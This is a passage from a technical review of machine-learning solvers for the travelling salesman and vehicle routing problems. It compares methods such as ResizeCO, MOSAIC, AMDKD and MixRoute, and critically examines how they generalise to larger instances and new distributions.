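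### Rebuilding pieces of a tour

Another approach uses the network only to rebuild parts of a solution. SIL starts from a complete solution, cuts out segments and has the network rebuild each one between its fixed end points. It keeps the new segment if it is shorter than the old one. The segments can be about as large as the training instances, however large the full instance is.

DRHG (destroy and repair using hyper-graphs) can change connections between several parts of a tour at once. It removes some connections and reduces each surviving stretch to its two ends, because the points between them do not matter. If the removals leave 50 single points and 25 intact stretches on a 1,000-point tour, the network solves a problem with 50 + 2 × 25 = 100 points.

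Both methods can miss improvements that require changes in many places at once. If a tour visits whole regions in a poor order, rebuilding short stretches will not correct the order.

SIL also trains on large instances. It repairs its solutions, learns to imitate the improved versions, and repeats the process. In tests by Davidovitch and colleagues, who call it SIT, its gap after ten rounds of repair was 0.9% at 500 points, 1.2% at 1,000 and 3.0% at 10,000. Those runs used models trained near each test size, so the gaps reflect both repair and larger training instances. They are not comparable with the gaps for BQ and LEHD, which trained on at most 100 points.

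### Training at the target size

If a solver fails because its test instances are too large, the direct remedy is to train it on large ones, but doing this from scratch takes a lot of computation. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues trained a network on 12.8 million maps of 200 points for 500 hours, and it still did worse than the farthest insertion heuristic. A network trained on maps of 20 to 50 points did better on 200-point maps than the network trained directly on that size. Fine-tuning this second network on 1.28 million maps of 200 points improved it further, though not enough to beat farthest insertion.

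Active Search, which continues training on the test instances, also improved the network trained on small maps. This is deliberate overfitting, and it does no harm as long as those instances are the only ones that matter.

Efficient Active Search, which Hottung, Kwon and Tierney introduced in 2022, reduces the computation this takes by changing only a small part of the solver. It repeatedly samples solutions to a single test instance from a trained network such as POMO's. After each batch, a policy gradient update makes the choices in shorter solutions more likely, and the search keeps the best solution found. The update may change only the embeddings of that instance's points, or only a small layer added for it. The original weights stay fixed, so a computer can process many instances in parallel with one shared network. However, every new instance needs its own search, and nothing learned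 on one carries over to the next.

Davidovitch and colleagues fine-tune once for each target size instead. Their method, ResizeCO, starts from a diffusion solver, which learns to restore hidden parts of good solutions. For the TSP, the procedure is as follows:

1. The network trains on 1.26 million solved maps of 100 points. Each example hides a random share of the connections in an optimal tour, and the network predicts them.
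2. Given an unsolved map of the target size, the network produces a score p_ij for every possible connection between two points.
3. The algorithm builds a group of tours from different starting points. From point i, it goes to an unvisited point j with probability p_ij divided by the sum of the scores for all unvisited points.
4. It improves each tour with up to 100 steps of 2-opt. The reward is minus the length of the improved tour.
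5. GRPO compares the rewards within the group and makes the choices in the shorter tours more likely. For targets up to 1,000 points, a penalty also keeps the scores close to those of the original network.

The 2-opt procedure has to stop early. If it ran to the end, the tours in a group could become equally good, and GRPO would have no differences to learn from.

No step after the first requires solved instances. This matters for large problems, since the reference solutions for vehicle routing with 10,000 customers took four hours each to compute. Fine-tuning still takes substantial computation. Targets of 500 or 1,000 points took up to 200,000 training steps on a single GPU, and targets of 10,000 points took 30,000 steps on a more powerful one.

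The researchers removed parts of the method to measure what each contributes. These are the TSP gaps:

| Version | From 100 to 500 points | From 100 to 1,000 | From 500 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.33% | 0.81% | 0.21% |
| No fine-tuning at the target size | 2.71% | 3.23% | 0.77% |
| No prior training on small maps | 2.29% | 2.67% | 2.75% |

The best results require both stages. Skipping the small maps hurts performance about as much as skipping the large ones, and hurts it more when the small maps have 500 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that learning from large maps alone is inefficient.

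Fine-tuning makes the largest difference at 10,000 points. MaskCO, the diffusion solver that ResizeCO builds on, had a gap of 362% at that size when trained only on 100-point instances. ResizeCO reached 4.0% by fine-tuning first at 1,000 points and then at 10,000. Fine-tuning one model on a mixture of target sizes worked nearly as well, with gaps of 0.4%, 1.0% and 4.3% at 500, 1,000 and 10,000 points, so a solver doesn't need a separate model for each size.

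Conventional solvers remain stronger on the largest TSP maps. The fastest setting of LKH-3 solved 16 maps of 10,000 points with a gap of only 0.09%, though it took 5.6 minutes and ResizeCO took 43 seconds. LKH-3 ran on one processor core while ResizeCO used a GPU, so the speed comparison depends on the hardware.

Training on instances of the target size removes only the shift in size. ResizeCO's solutions were slightly shorter than the reference solutions on synthetic vehicle routing instances with 10,000 customers, but 8.6% longer on library instances of similar size. Routes in the library instances serve 21 to 100 customers each, compared with about 10 in training, and the customers are not evenly scattered.

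### Choosing which part to solve

A large vehicle routing problem can also be split into smaller ones that a conventional solver handles well. Learning to Delegate, a 2021 method, repeatedly selects a group of neighbouring routes from the current solution, has a solver reoptimise the routing of their customers, and keeps the result if the total length falls. A neural network chooses the group by predicting how much each candidate group would improve. The solver receives only small problems, but the network can still overfit.

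In *Revisiting Learning to Delegate*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced the network with a program written by a language model, GPT-6 Astra. The language model proposed an idea and a program, received the program's results and tried again. It made 157 proposals, which the researchers scored on 90 instances with 500 customers. They then compared the twelve best programs on 90 further instances and chose the winner for the main tests. The search took 22 hours on up to 90 processor cores and was billed at about $110.

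The table gives the average percentage by which each method shortened the starting solution within a fixed time. The simple rule, which involves no learning, groups nearby routes and gives priority to those tried least. One of the two networks was trained on uniform instances and the other on clustered and mixed ones. The first row covers the kinds of instance used to develop the networks and the program. The instances in the other rows come from a generator that also varies the depot's position, the demands and the vehicle capacity.

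| Instances, repair solver | Program | Simple rule | Network, uniform | Network, clustered and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, 500 customers, LKH | 5.20 | 5.27 | 5.35 | 5.37 |
| New, 500, LKH | 7.51 | 7.55 | 7.27 | 7.00 |
| New, 1,000, LKH | 4.10 | 4.06 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| New, 2,000, LKH | 2.71 | 2.70 | 2.22 | 2.09 |
| New, 500, HGS | 7.84 | 7.91 | 7.88 | 7.80 |
| New, 1,000, HGS | 4.53 | 4.56 | 4.44 | 4.35 |
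| New, 2,000, HGS | 3.16 | 3.14 | 3.08 | 2.91 |

The networks outperformed the simple rule by about 0.1 percentage points on familiar instances but did worse than it by 0.3 to 0.6 points on new instances repaired with LKH. Most of this deficit was already present at 500 customers, so the change in the kind of instance hurt performance more than the change in size.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that their program transfers better than the networks, and with LKH it clearly does. But it did not clearly beat the simple rule in any of the seven tests, and it did slightly worse than the rule on the familiar instances. The program seems to have avoided the networks' overfitting without learning much that the rule lacked.

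The selection process was also unreliable. The chosen program ranked eighth in the first round and first in the second, but the programs ranked second and third in the second round outperformed it in all seven tests. The researchers added these two only after looking at the transfer results, so their success needs confirmation on new instances. Still, their better result on familiar instances suggests that the second-round scores were too close to separate the best programs.

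### Programs that fit their training size

Language models can also write programs that build a complete solution. In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) developed such programs on 50-point instances. They compared each program's choices with those of the neural solver LEHD in the same situations and gave the disagreements to the language model. The finished programs run without a neural network. They produced shorter routes than programs developed from final scores alone, including on larger instances.

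A short program doesn't have millions of weights that could store its training data, but it can still contain thresholds and rules that suit one instance size. In *MOSAIC*, Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri (2026) tested this on the TSP and on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. The language-model methods all used GPT-5-nano and developed their programs on TSP maps of 50 points or knapsack problems with 100 items. The table gives the gaps when each method runs its three best programs and keeps the best solution to each instance.

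| Method | TSP, 50 | TSP, 100 | TSP, 200 | Knapsack, 50 | Knapsack, 100 | Knapsack, 200 | Knapsack, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written greedy rule | 21.9% | 25.3% | 27.8% | 0.57% | 0.26% | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| MCTS-AHD | 7.6% | 10.6% | 15.5% | 0.50% | 0.32% | 0.54% | 0.69% |
| PathWise | 6.6% | 10.0% | 15.2% | 0.44% | 0.29% | 0.49% | 0.57% |
| MOSAIC | 6.0% | 9.1% | 12.2% | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.18% |

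The TSP figures are hard to interpret because the greedy rule also gets worse as maps grow, so part of the increase may come from the problem itself. The knapsack figures are clearer. The greedy rule improves steadily with size, but programs from two earlier methods, MCTS-AHD and PathWise, do best at 100 items and worse at smaller and larger sizes. At 500 items, their gaps are four to five times as large as the greedy rule's. One would expect this pattern from programs that had fitted their training size. The pattern was much weaker when GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, so it also depends on the language model.

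MOSAIC changes the instances during development to prevent such fitting. It takes two programs and searches for instances on which one does well and the other badly. It sorts these instances by features such as how their distances vary, and keeps a specialist program for each kind. This reduced the gaps at every size, but at 500 items MOSAIC's three best programs were still slightly worse than the greedy rule.

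The changing instances account for only part of the improvement. When Gungordu and colleagues kept the original instances throughout, the average TSP gap at 50 and 100 points rose from 9.6% to 10.2%. When they removed the system of specialists and kept a single population of programs, the gap rose to 13.1%.

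## More varied training data or a better network: the dispute over mixed distributions

Most of the routing solvers described so far trained on uniform instances with one fixed vehicle capacity. For several years, researchers tried to make solvers more robust mainly by changing the training data, because they assumed that a solver must see many distributions to cope with new ones. In November 2026, Yi and colleagues challenged this assumption with MixRoute, a version of POMO that trains only on uniform instances but rescales its activations differently from the original.

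The simplest way to vary the data is to draw each training instance from one of K distributions, D₁ to D_K. If L(θ, x) is the length of the solution that a solver with weights θ produces for instance x, training then minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[L(\theta, x)\big]$$

where the weights w_k add up to 1 and set each distribution's share of the training. Ordinary training is the case K = 1. Domain randomisation for drones follows the same principle. Most of the methods below either choose the weights more carefully or add something to this objective.

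### Training for the worst distribution

A solver that minimises average length can neglect rare kinds of instance because they barely affect the average. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Solve Routing Problems via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, therefore minimise the loss on the worst distribution:

$$\min_\theta \max_k \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_k}\big[L(\theta, x)\big]$$

Their algorithm alternates between improving the solver and raising the weight of distributions with a high loss. They also gave the solver a small convolutional network that describes each point's ten nearest neighbours.

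Each main training set contained 100,000 uniform instances and 10,000 of one other kind, such as clusters or a grid. On the rare grid instances with 100 points, POMO had a TSP gap of 4.13%. The convolutional network alone cut this to 3.50%, robust training alone to 1.63%, and the two together to 1.25%. The gap over all test instances also halved, from 2.04% to 1.02%, so the improvement on rare instances did not come at the expense of common ones.

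The robust objective may not account for all of the improvement. The algorithm first picks a distribution and then draws a batch of instances from it. If it picks the distributions equally often, rare instances make up half of the training data instead of 9%, and rebalancing the data alone might have produced a similar improvement. The paper does not compare the method with POMO trained on balanced data.

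The objective also measures loss by raw tour length. Tours are usually longer on uniform maps than on clustered ones, so uniform maps can count as the worst case even when the solver's optimality gap is larger on clustered ones. This may not have affected the experiments, where the rare instances happened to have longer tours. Minimax-regret training, used in the maze experiments, avoids the problem by measuring how far the return falls short of the best achievable return.

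### Learning from several teachers

Bi and colleagues choose distributions by optimality gap instead of length. Their method, AMDKD (adaptive multi-distribution knowledge distillation), first trains three teachers, one each on uniform points, clustered points and a mixture of the two. A student then learns from one teacher at a time, more often from those whose distributions it currently solves worst. It minimises

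$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x)] + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_t \text{KL}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big]$$

where s_t is the situation at step t of a tour built by the student. It matters that the student builds the tour. When students learned from the teachers' tours instead, the average gap on vehicle routing with 50 customers rose from 0.90% to 10.42%. One likely reason is that a student's mistakes lead to situations that a good teacher's tours never reach.

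The student has fewer than half as many weights as a teacher. Bi and colleagues compared it with POMO networks of both sizes, trained on a plain mixture of the same three distributions. These are the gaps for 100 points:

| Solver | Weights | TSP, training layouts | TSP, new layouts | CVRP, training layouts | CVRP, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, mixed data | 0.49 million | 0.69% | 0.59% | 1.43% | 1.50% |
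| AMDKD | 0.49 million | 0.37% | 0.41% | 1.13% | 1.21% |
| POMO, mixed data | 1.20 million | 0.30% | 0.28% | 1.14% | 1.21% |

Distillation clearly helps the small network. But the full-size POMO, trained without teachers, does as well as the distilled network on vehicle routing and slightly better on the TSP.

The same comparison on library instances with 100 to 200 points suggests that the data matter more than the teachers. On TSPLIB, POMO had a gap of 29.7% after uniform training and 0.9% after mixed training, while AMDKD had a gap of 1.1%. The results published by Jiang and colleagues average 10.8% on these instances, which suggests that their training set was too small. Distillation helped further on the library's vehicle routing instances, where POMO had a gap of 14.2% after uniform training and 6.8% after mixed training, and AMDKD had a gap of 4.4%.

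### Training a solver to adapt

A single network may be unable to solve every kind of instance well. Meta-learning looks for weights that adapt quickly to a new kind. Manchanda and colleagues applied it to routing in 2022, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems*, developed it further. Their method minimises the loss that remains after one training step on a distribution:

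$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_k\Big[L_k\big(\theta - a \nabla L_k(\theta)\big)\Big]$$

Here L_k is the average loss on distribution k and a is the step size. The training data covered 341 combinations of size and layout, with 50 to 200 points. A scheduler moved from small instances to large ones and favoured layouts with large gaps.

For a fair comparison, Zhou and colleagues retrained the other methods on about the same number of instances from this collection. The table gives gaps for vehicle routing. The rotated layouts were not in the training data.

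| Method | 200 customers, rotated | 300 customers, uniform | 1,000 customers, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, released version | 5.7% | 12.3% | – |
| POMO, varied data | 3.3% | 5.7% | 22.4% |
| Earlier meta-learning method | 3.4% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| New meta-learning method | 2.9% | 4.1% | 14.7% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 2.8% | 3.9% | 10.3% |

Varied training data account for most of the improvement at 200 and 300 customers. Meta-learning adds little when the layout is new but the size is familiar, and nothing on the equivalent TSP test. Its benefit is much larger at 1,000 customers, five times the largest training size. In the last row, the solver took a training step on 1,000 extra instances from the test distribution, so that result is not zero-shot.

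### Varying capacity and delivery times

Training on varied customer layouts does not vary the vehicle's capacity. *Rethinking Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems with Different Constraint Tightness* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested solvers trained with a capacity of 50 and an average demand of 5, so that a vehicle could serve about ten customers. With a capacity of 10, a vehicle can serve only about two customers, while with a capacity of 500, one or two vehicles can serve all 100 and the problem is almost a TSP.

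When trained at a capacity of 50, POMO had a gap of 3.7% at that capacity, 20.3% at a capacity of 10 and 34.1% at 500. A POMO trained on the TSP had a gap of only 2.5% on the capacity-500 instances. The basic network can evidently solve such instances, but it learns a different strategy when trained at a capacity of 50.

The remedy was to draw a capacity C between 10 and 500 for each training instance:

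$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{C \sim U(10,\,500)}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\theta, x, C)\big]$$

Luo and colleagues applied this to a solver based on LEHD, and its average gap over seven capacities fell from 10.8% to 2.4%. Much of the drop came from the extreme case of a capacity of 10, where the gap fell from 45.6% to 1.9%. Over the other six capacities, the average fell from 5.0% to 2.5%.

The gap at the original capacity of 50 rose from 3.7% to 4.5%. To reduce this conflict, the researchers gave the network three sets of final layers, one for each third of the capacity range. This reduced the gap at 50 to 3.8% and the overall average to 1.9%. The experiment shows that one solver can learn the whole training range, but not that it can handle capacities outside it, because all the test capacities lay within that range.

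Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with time windows, the periods during which each customer accepts deliveries. Training POMO on windows of varied tightness cut its average gap from 19.6% to 12.1%, but raised the gap at the usual tightness from 11.4% to 12.4%.

### Distributions that change over time

The methods above all choose their training distributions in advance, but a delivery company's customers may change gradually. *Keep Rehearsing and Refining* (Pei, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined six months of delivery records from five cities. Within a region, customer locations tended to differ more between days that were further apart.

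A company could keep training its solver on the latest orders, but the solver may then suffer catastrophic forgetting, like the drone policies that trained on one track after another. This matters if old patterns return. Pei and colleagues store a sample of past instances together with the solver's action probabilities on them. Their method, DREE (dual replay with experience enhancement), minimises

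$$L_{\text{new}} + \alpha L_{\text{copy}} + \beta L_{\text{old}}$$

The first term is the loss on current instances. L_copy penalises the solver for departing from the stored probabilities, and L_old is the loss when it solves old instances again. If the solver finds a better solution to an old instance, that solution replaces the stored one, so the solver doesn't keep imitating its early mistakes.

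DREE outperformed earlier lifelong-learning methods on drifting synthetic instances and the delivery data. The earlier methods assume that each distribution lasts long enough for thorough training.

The definition of distance can also change between tasks. If two points are 0.3 apart horizontally and 0.4 vertically, the direct distance is 0.5, but the distance along a street grid is 0.7. The shortest tour can therefore change even if no customer moves. *Lifelong Learner* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains a solver on several distance measures in turn. The solver keeps part of its attention weights from one measure to the next and regularly trains on the earlier ones again. It outperformed other neural solvers on most of the problems tested, which included instances with up to 18,000 points.

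### How normalisation can tie a solver to its training data

Yi and colleagues leave the data alone and change the network's normalisation layers. A neural solver describes each point by a list of numbers, called features. A normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides the result by a standard deviation, which helps to keep training stable. Three common types calculate these over different sets of values:

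- Instance normalisation uses the values of one feature at all the points of one instance.
- Layer normalisation uses all the features of one point.
- Batch normalisation uses the values of one feature at all the points in a batch of instances. After training, it normally uses stored averages from the training data.

POMO uses instance normalisation, which can remove information that a solver needs. Solvers receive each customer's demand as a fraction of the vehicle's capacity. With a mean demand of 5, raising the capacity from 20 to 250 cuts the mean input from 0.25 to 0.02. Suppose one feature is simply this fraction, the solver trained at a capacity of 50, and an instance has three customers with demands of 4, 5 and 6:

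| | Capacity 20 | Capacity 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.200, 0.250, 0.300 | 0.016, 0.020, 0.024 |
| After instance normalisation | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| After batch normalisation | 1.94, 2.90, 3.87 | −1.63, −1.55, −1.47 |

Instance normalisation makes the two cases identical, although a vehicle could serve about four such customers in one and 50 in the other. Batch normalisation preserves the difference because it compares both cases with the training data. But this feature ranged only from −1.55 to 1.55 in training, so the later layers were never trained on values as large as 3.87. Layer normalisation doesn't depend on the other points, but it discards the overall size of a point's features. A real network loses less information because its features combine demands with positions.

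MixRoute applies all three types and learns how to combine them. For a point with features x_n in an instance whose average features are c, a small gate computes three weights that add up to 1:

$$g = \text{softmax}\big(W[x_n; c] + b\big)$$

The output of the layer is then

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_n + \alpha\big(g_1 \hat x_n^{\text{instance}} + g_2 \hat x_n^{\text{layer}} + g_3 \hat x_n^{\text{batch}}\big)$$

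where training also sets W, b and α. The initial value of b favours batch normalisation, with a weight of about 58% against 21% for each of the others. After training, the average weights at one point in the last encoder layer were 77% for batch, 19% for layer and 5% for instance normalisation.

### Results on 179 test settings

Yi and colleagues tested the solvers on 54 unfamiliar layouts, such as rings, stripes and clusters. They used each layout for the TSP, the CVRP and the CVRP with time windows. Five demand patterns, five capacities and seven time-window patterns bring the total to 179 settings, all with 100 points. These are the average gaps:

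| Solver | Training layouts | TSP | CVRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | Uniform | 1.70% | 2.83% |
| AMDKD | Uniform, clustered, mixed | 1.05% | 1.41% |
| MixRoute | Uniform | 0.87% | 0.72% |

MixRoute has the lowest average gap on both problems, even though it was not trained on any unusual layout. However, POMO's CVRP average includes two large failures. Its gap was 43% when customers lay on a thin ring and 51% when they lay on two narrow lines, with three quarters of the customers on one line. MixRoute's gaps in these settings were −3% and 2%. Gaps can be negative because the reference solver, LKH3, had a limited number of attempts. Without these two settings, POMO's average would be roughly 1.8% and MixRoute's 0.8%, and the difference between them would be about half as large.

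Varied training data still have an advantage in some tests. On clustered TSP maps, AMDKD had a gap of 1.1% and MixRoute 2.1%. The solver that Luo and colleagues trained on varied capacities also handled capacity changes better:

| Capacity | POMO | MixRoute | Varied capacities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 80 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| 120 | 5.9% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 18.0% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
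| 250 | 27.5% | 8.8% | 0.8% |
| All instances pooled | 8.34% | 3.36% | 1.68% |

MixRoute is much less sensitive to capacity than POMO, but it beats the solver trained on varied capacities only at a capacity of 80, close to its training capacity of 50. The two solvers also have different networks, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

When the width of the time windows changed, MixRoute had a gap of 12.6%, worse than POMO's 7.7%. This may be a drawback of letting unfamiliar values through. The solver trained on varied windows did no better, with a gap of 12.8%. But its gap was 19.4% even on ordinary instances, so its training set-up probably did not match the test.

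On seven sets of instances from CVRPLIB, the standard vehicle routing library, MixRoute reduced POMO's average gap from 11.80% to 7.94%. These instances have up to 1,000 customers, so they test size as well as layout. The remaining gap is large compared with the 0.85% that the conventional solver HGS averaged in tests by Ba and colleagues, although those tests used a different selection of instances.

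### What the comparison leaves out

Yi and colleagues say they used released versions of all the other neural solvers, so the solvers differ in more than their normalisation or training data. The AMDKD student, for example, has a narrower network than MixRoute, and Bi and colleagues found that a full-size student did better. The comparison also lacks a POMO retrained on mixed layouts, which had matched or beaten AMDKD on most of the earlier tests.

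A further experiment is more informative because it changes only the normalisation. Yi and colleagues trained versions of POMO on uniform CVRP instances with each type. The table gives average gaps over their eleven families of unfamiliar instances and over the nine that change only the layout, with AMDKD for comparison:

| Solver | All eleven families | Nine layout families |
|---|---|---|
| POMO, instance normalisation | 3.17% | 2.8% |
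| POMO, layer normalisation | 1.76% | 1.3% |
| POMO, no normalisation | 1.41% | 1.1% |
| POMO, equal mix of all three | 1.20% | 0.8% |
| POMO, batch normalisation | 1.06% | 0.7% |
| MixRoute | 0.88% | 0.6% |
| AMDKD | 1.62% | 1.2% |

Batch normalisation alone provides more than nine tenths of MixRoute's improvement over POMO. Even removing normalisation more than halves POMO's gap. Mixing normalisations equally does worse than using batch normalisation alone, although Yi and colleagues attribute the gain to mixing. POMO's main weakness in these tests seems to be instance normalisation, and the learned gate adds a smaller benefit.

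That benefit is also somewhat uncertain. Four MixRoute training runs had averages ranging from 0.47% to 0.60% over six of the families, while the difference between MixRoute and batch normalisation over all eleven families is 0.18 points. The first row is also unclear, because the paper describes all the POMO versions in this experiment as sharing MixRoute's training procedure, but the row's scores are identical to those it reports for the released POMO.

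Yi and colleagues also measured how far the average of the points' features moved when the distribution changed, but this measurement does little to explain why MixRoute finds better routes. On the settings where MixRoute improved most, the average moved by 2.3 to 4.9 units in MixRoute and by at most 0.11 in POMO. POMO's average could hardly have moved, because instance normalisation fixes each feature's average over an instance at a learned constant.

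These reservations weaken the case for mixing distributions more than they weaken the case against varied data. A POMO with batch normalisation, trained only on uniform instances, outperformed AMDKD even on changes of layout, which AMDKD's extra training was meant to address. In earlier papers, varied data may have helped partly by compensating for a poor choice of normalisation.

### Using both remedies

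A solver can have both better normalisation and more varied data, and earlier experiments suggest that changes to the network and the training can complement each other. Jiang and colleagues obtained their lowest gaps only with both their convolutional network and robust training. Luo and colleagues got the best results from varied capacities when they used separate final layers, which reduced the conflict between tight and loose limits.

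Combining varied training data with a better network would probably help more with some types of shift than others. MixRoute has little room to improve on many of the layouts but much more on loose capacities, where training on a range of capacities is an obvious remedy. The method itself may help less in solvers such as BQ and LEHD, which have few encoder layers where the new normalisation can be added.

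A direct test would be to train POMO with instance normalisation, batch normalisation and the learned mix, each on both uniform and varied data. Keeping the network size and number of instances the same would separate the effects of normalisation and data, and show whether they add up. MixRoute took about 91 hours to train for the CVRP on a single consumer GPU, so the experiment would need fairly little compute.
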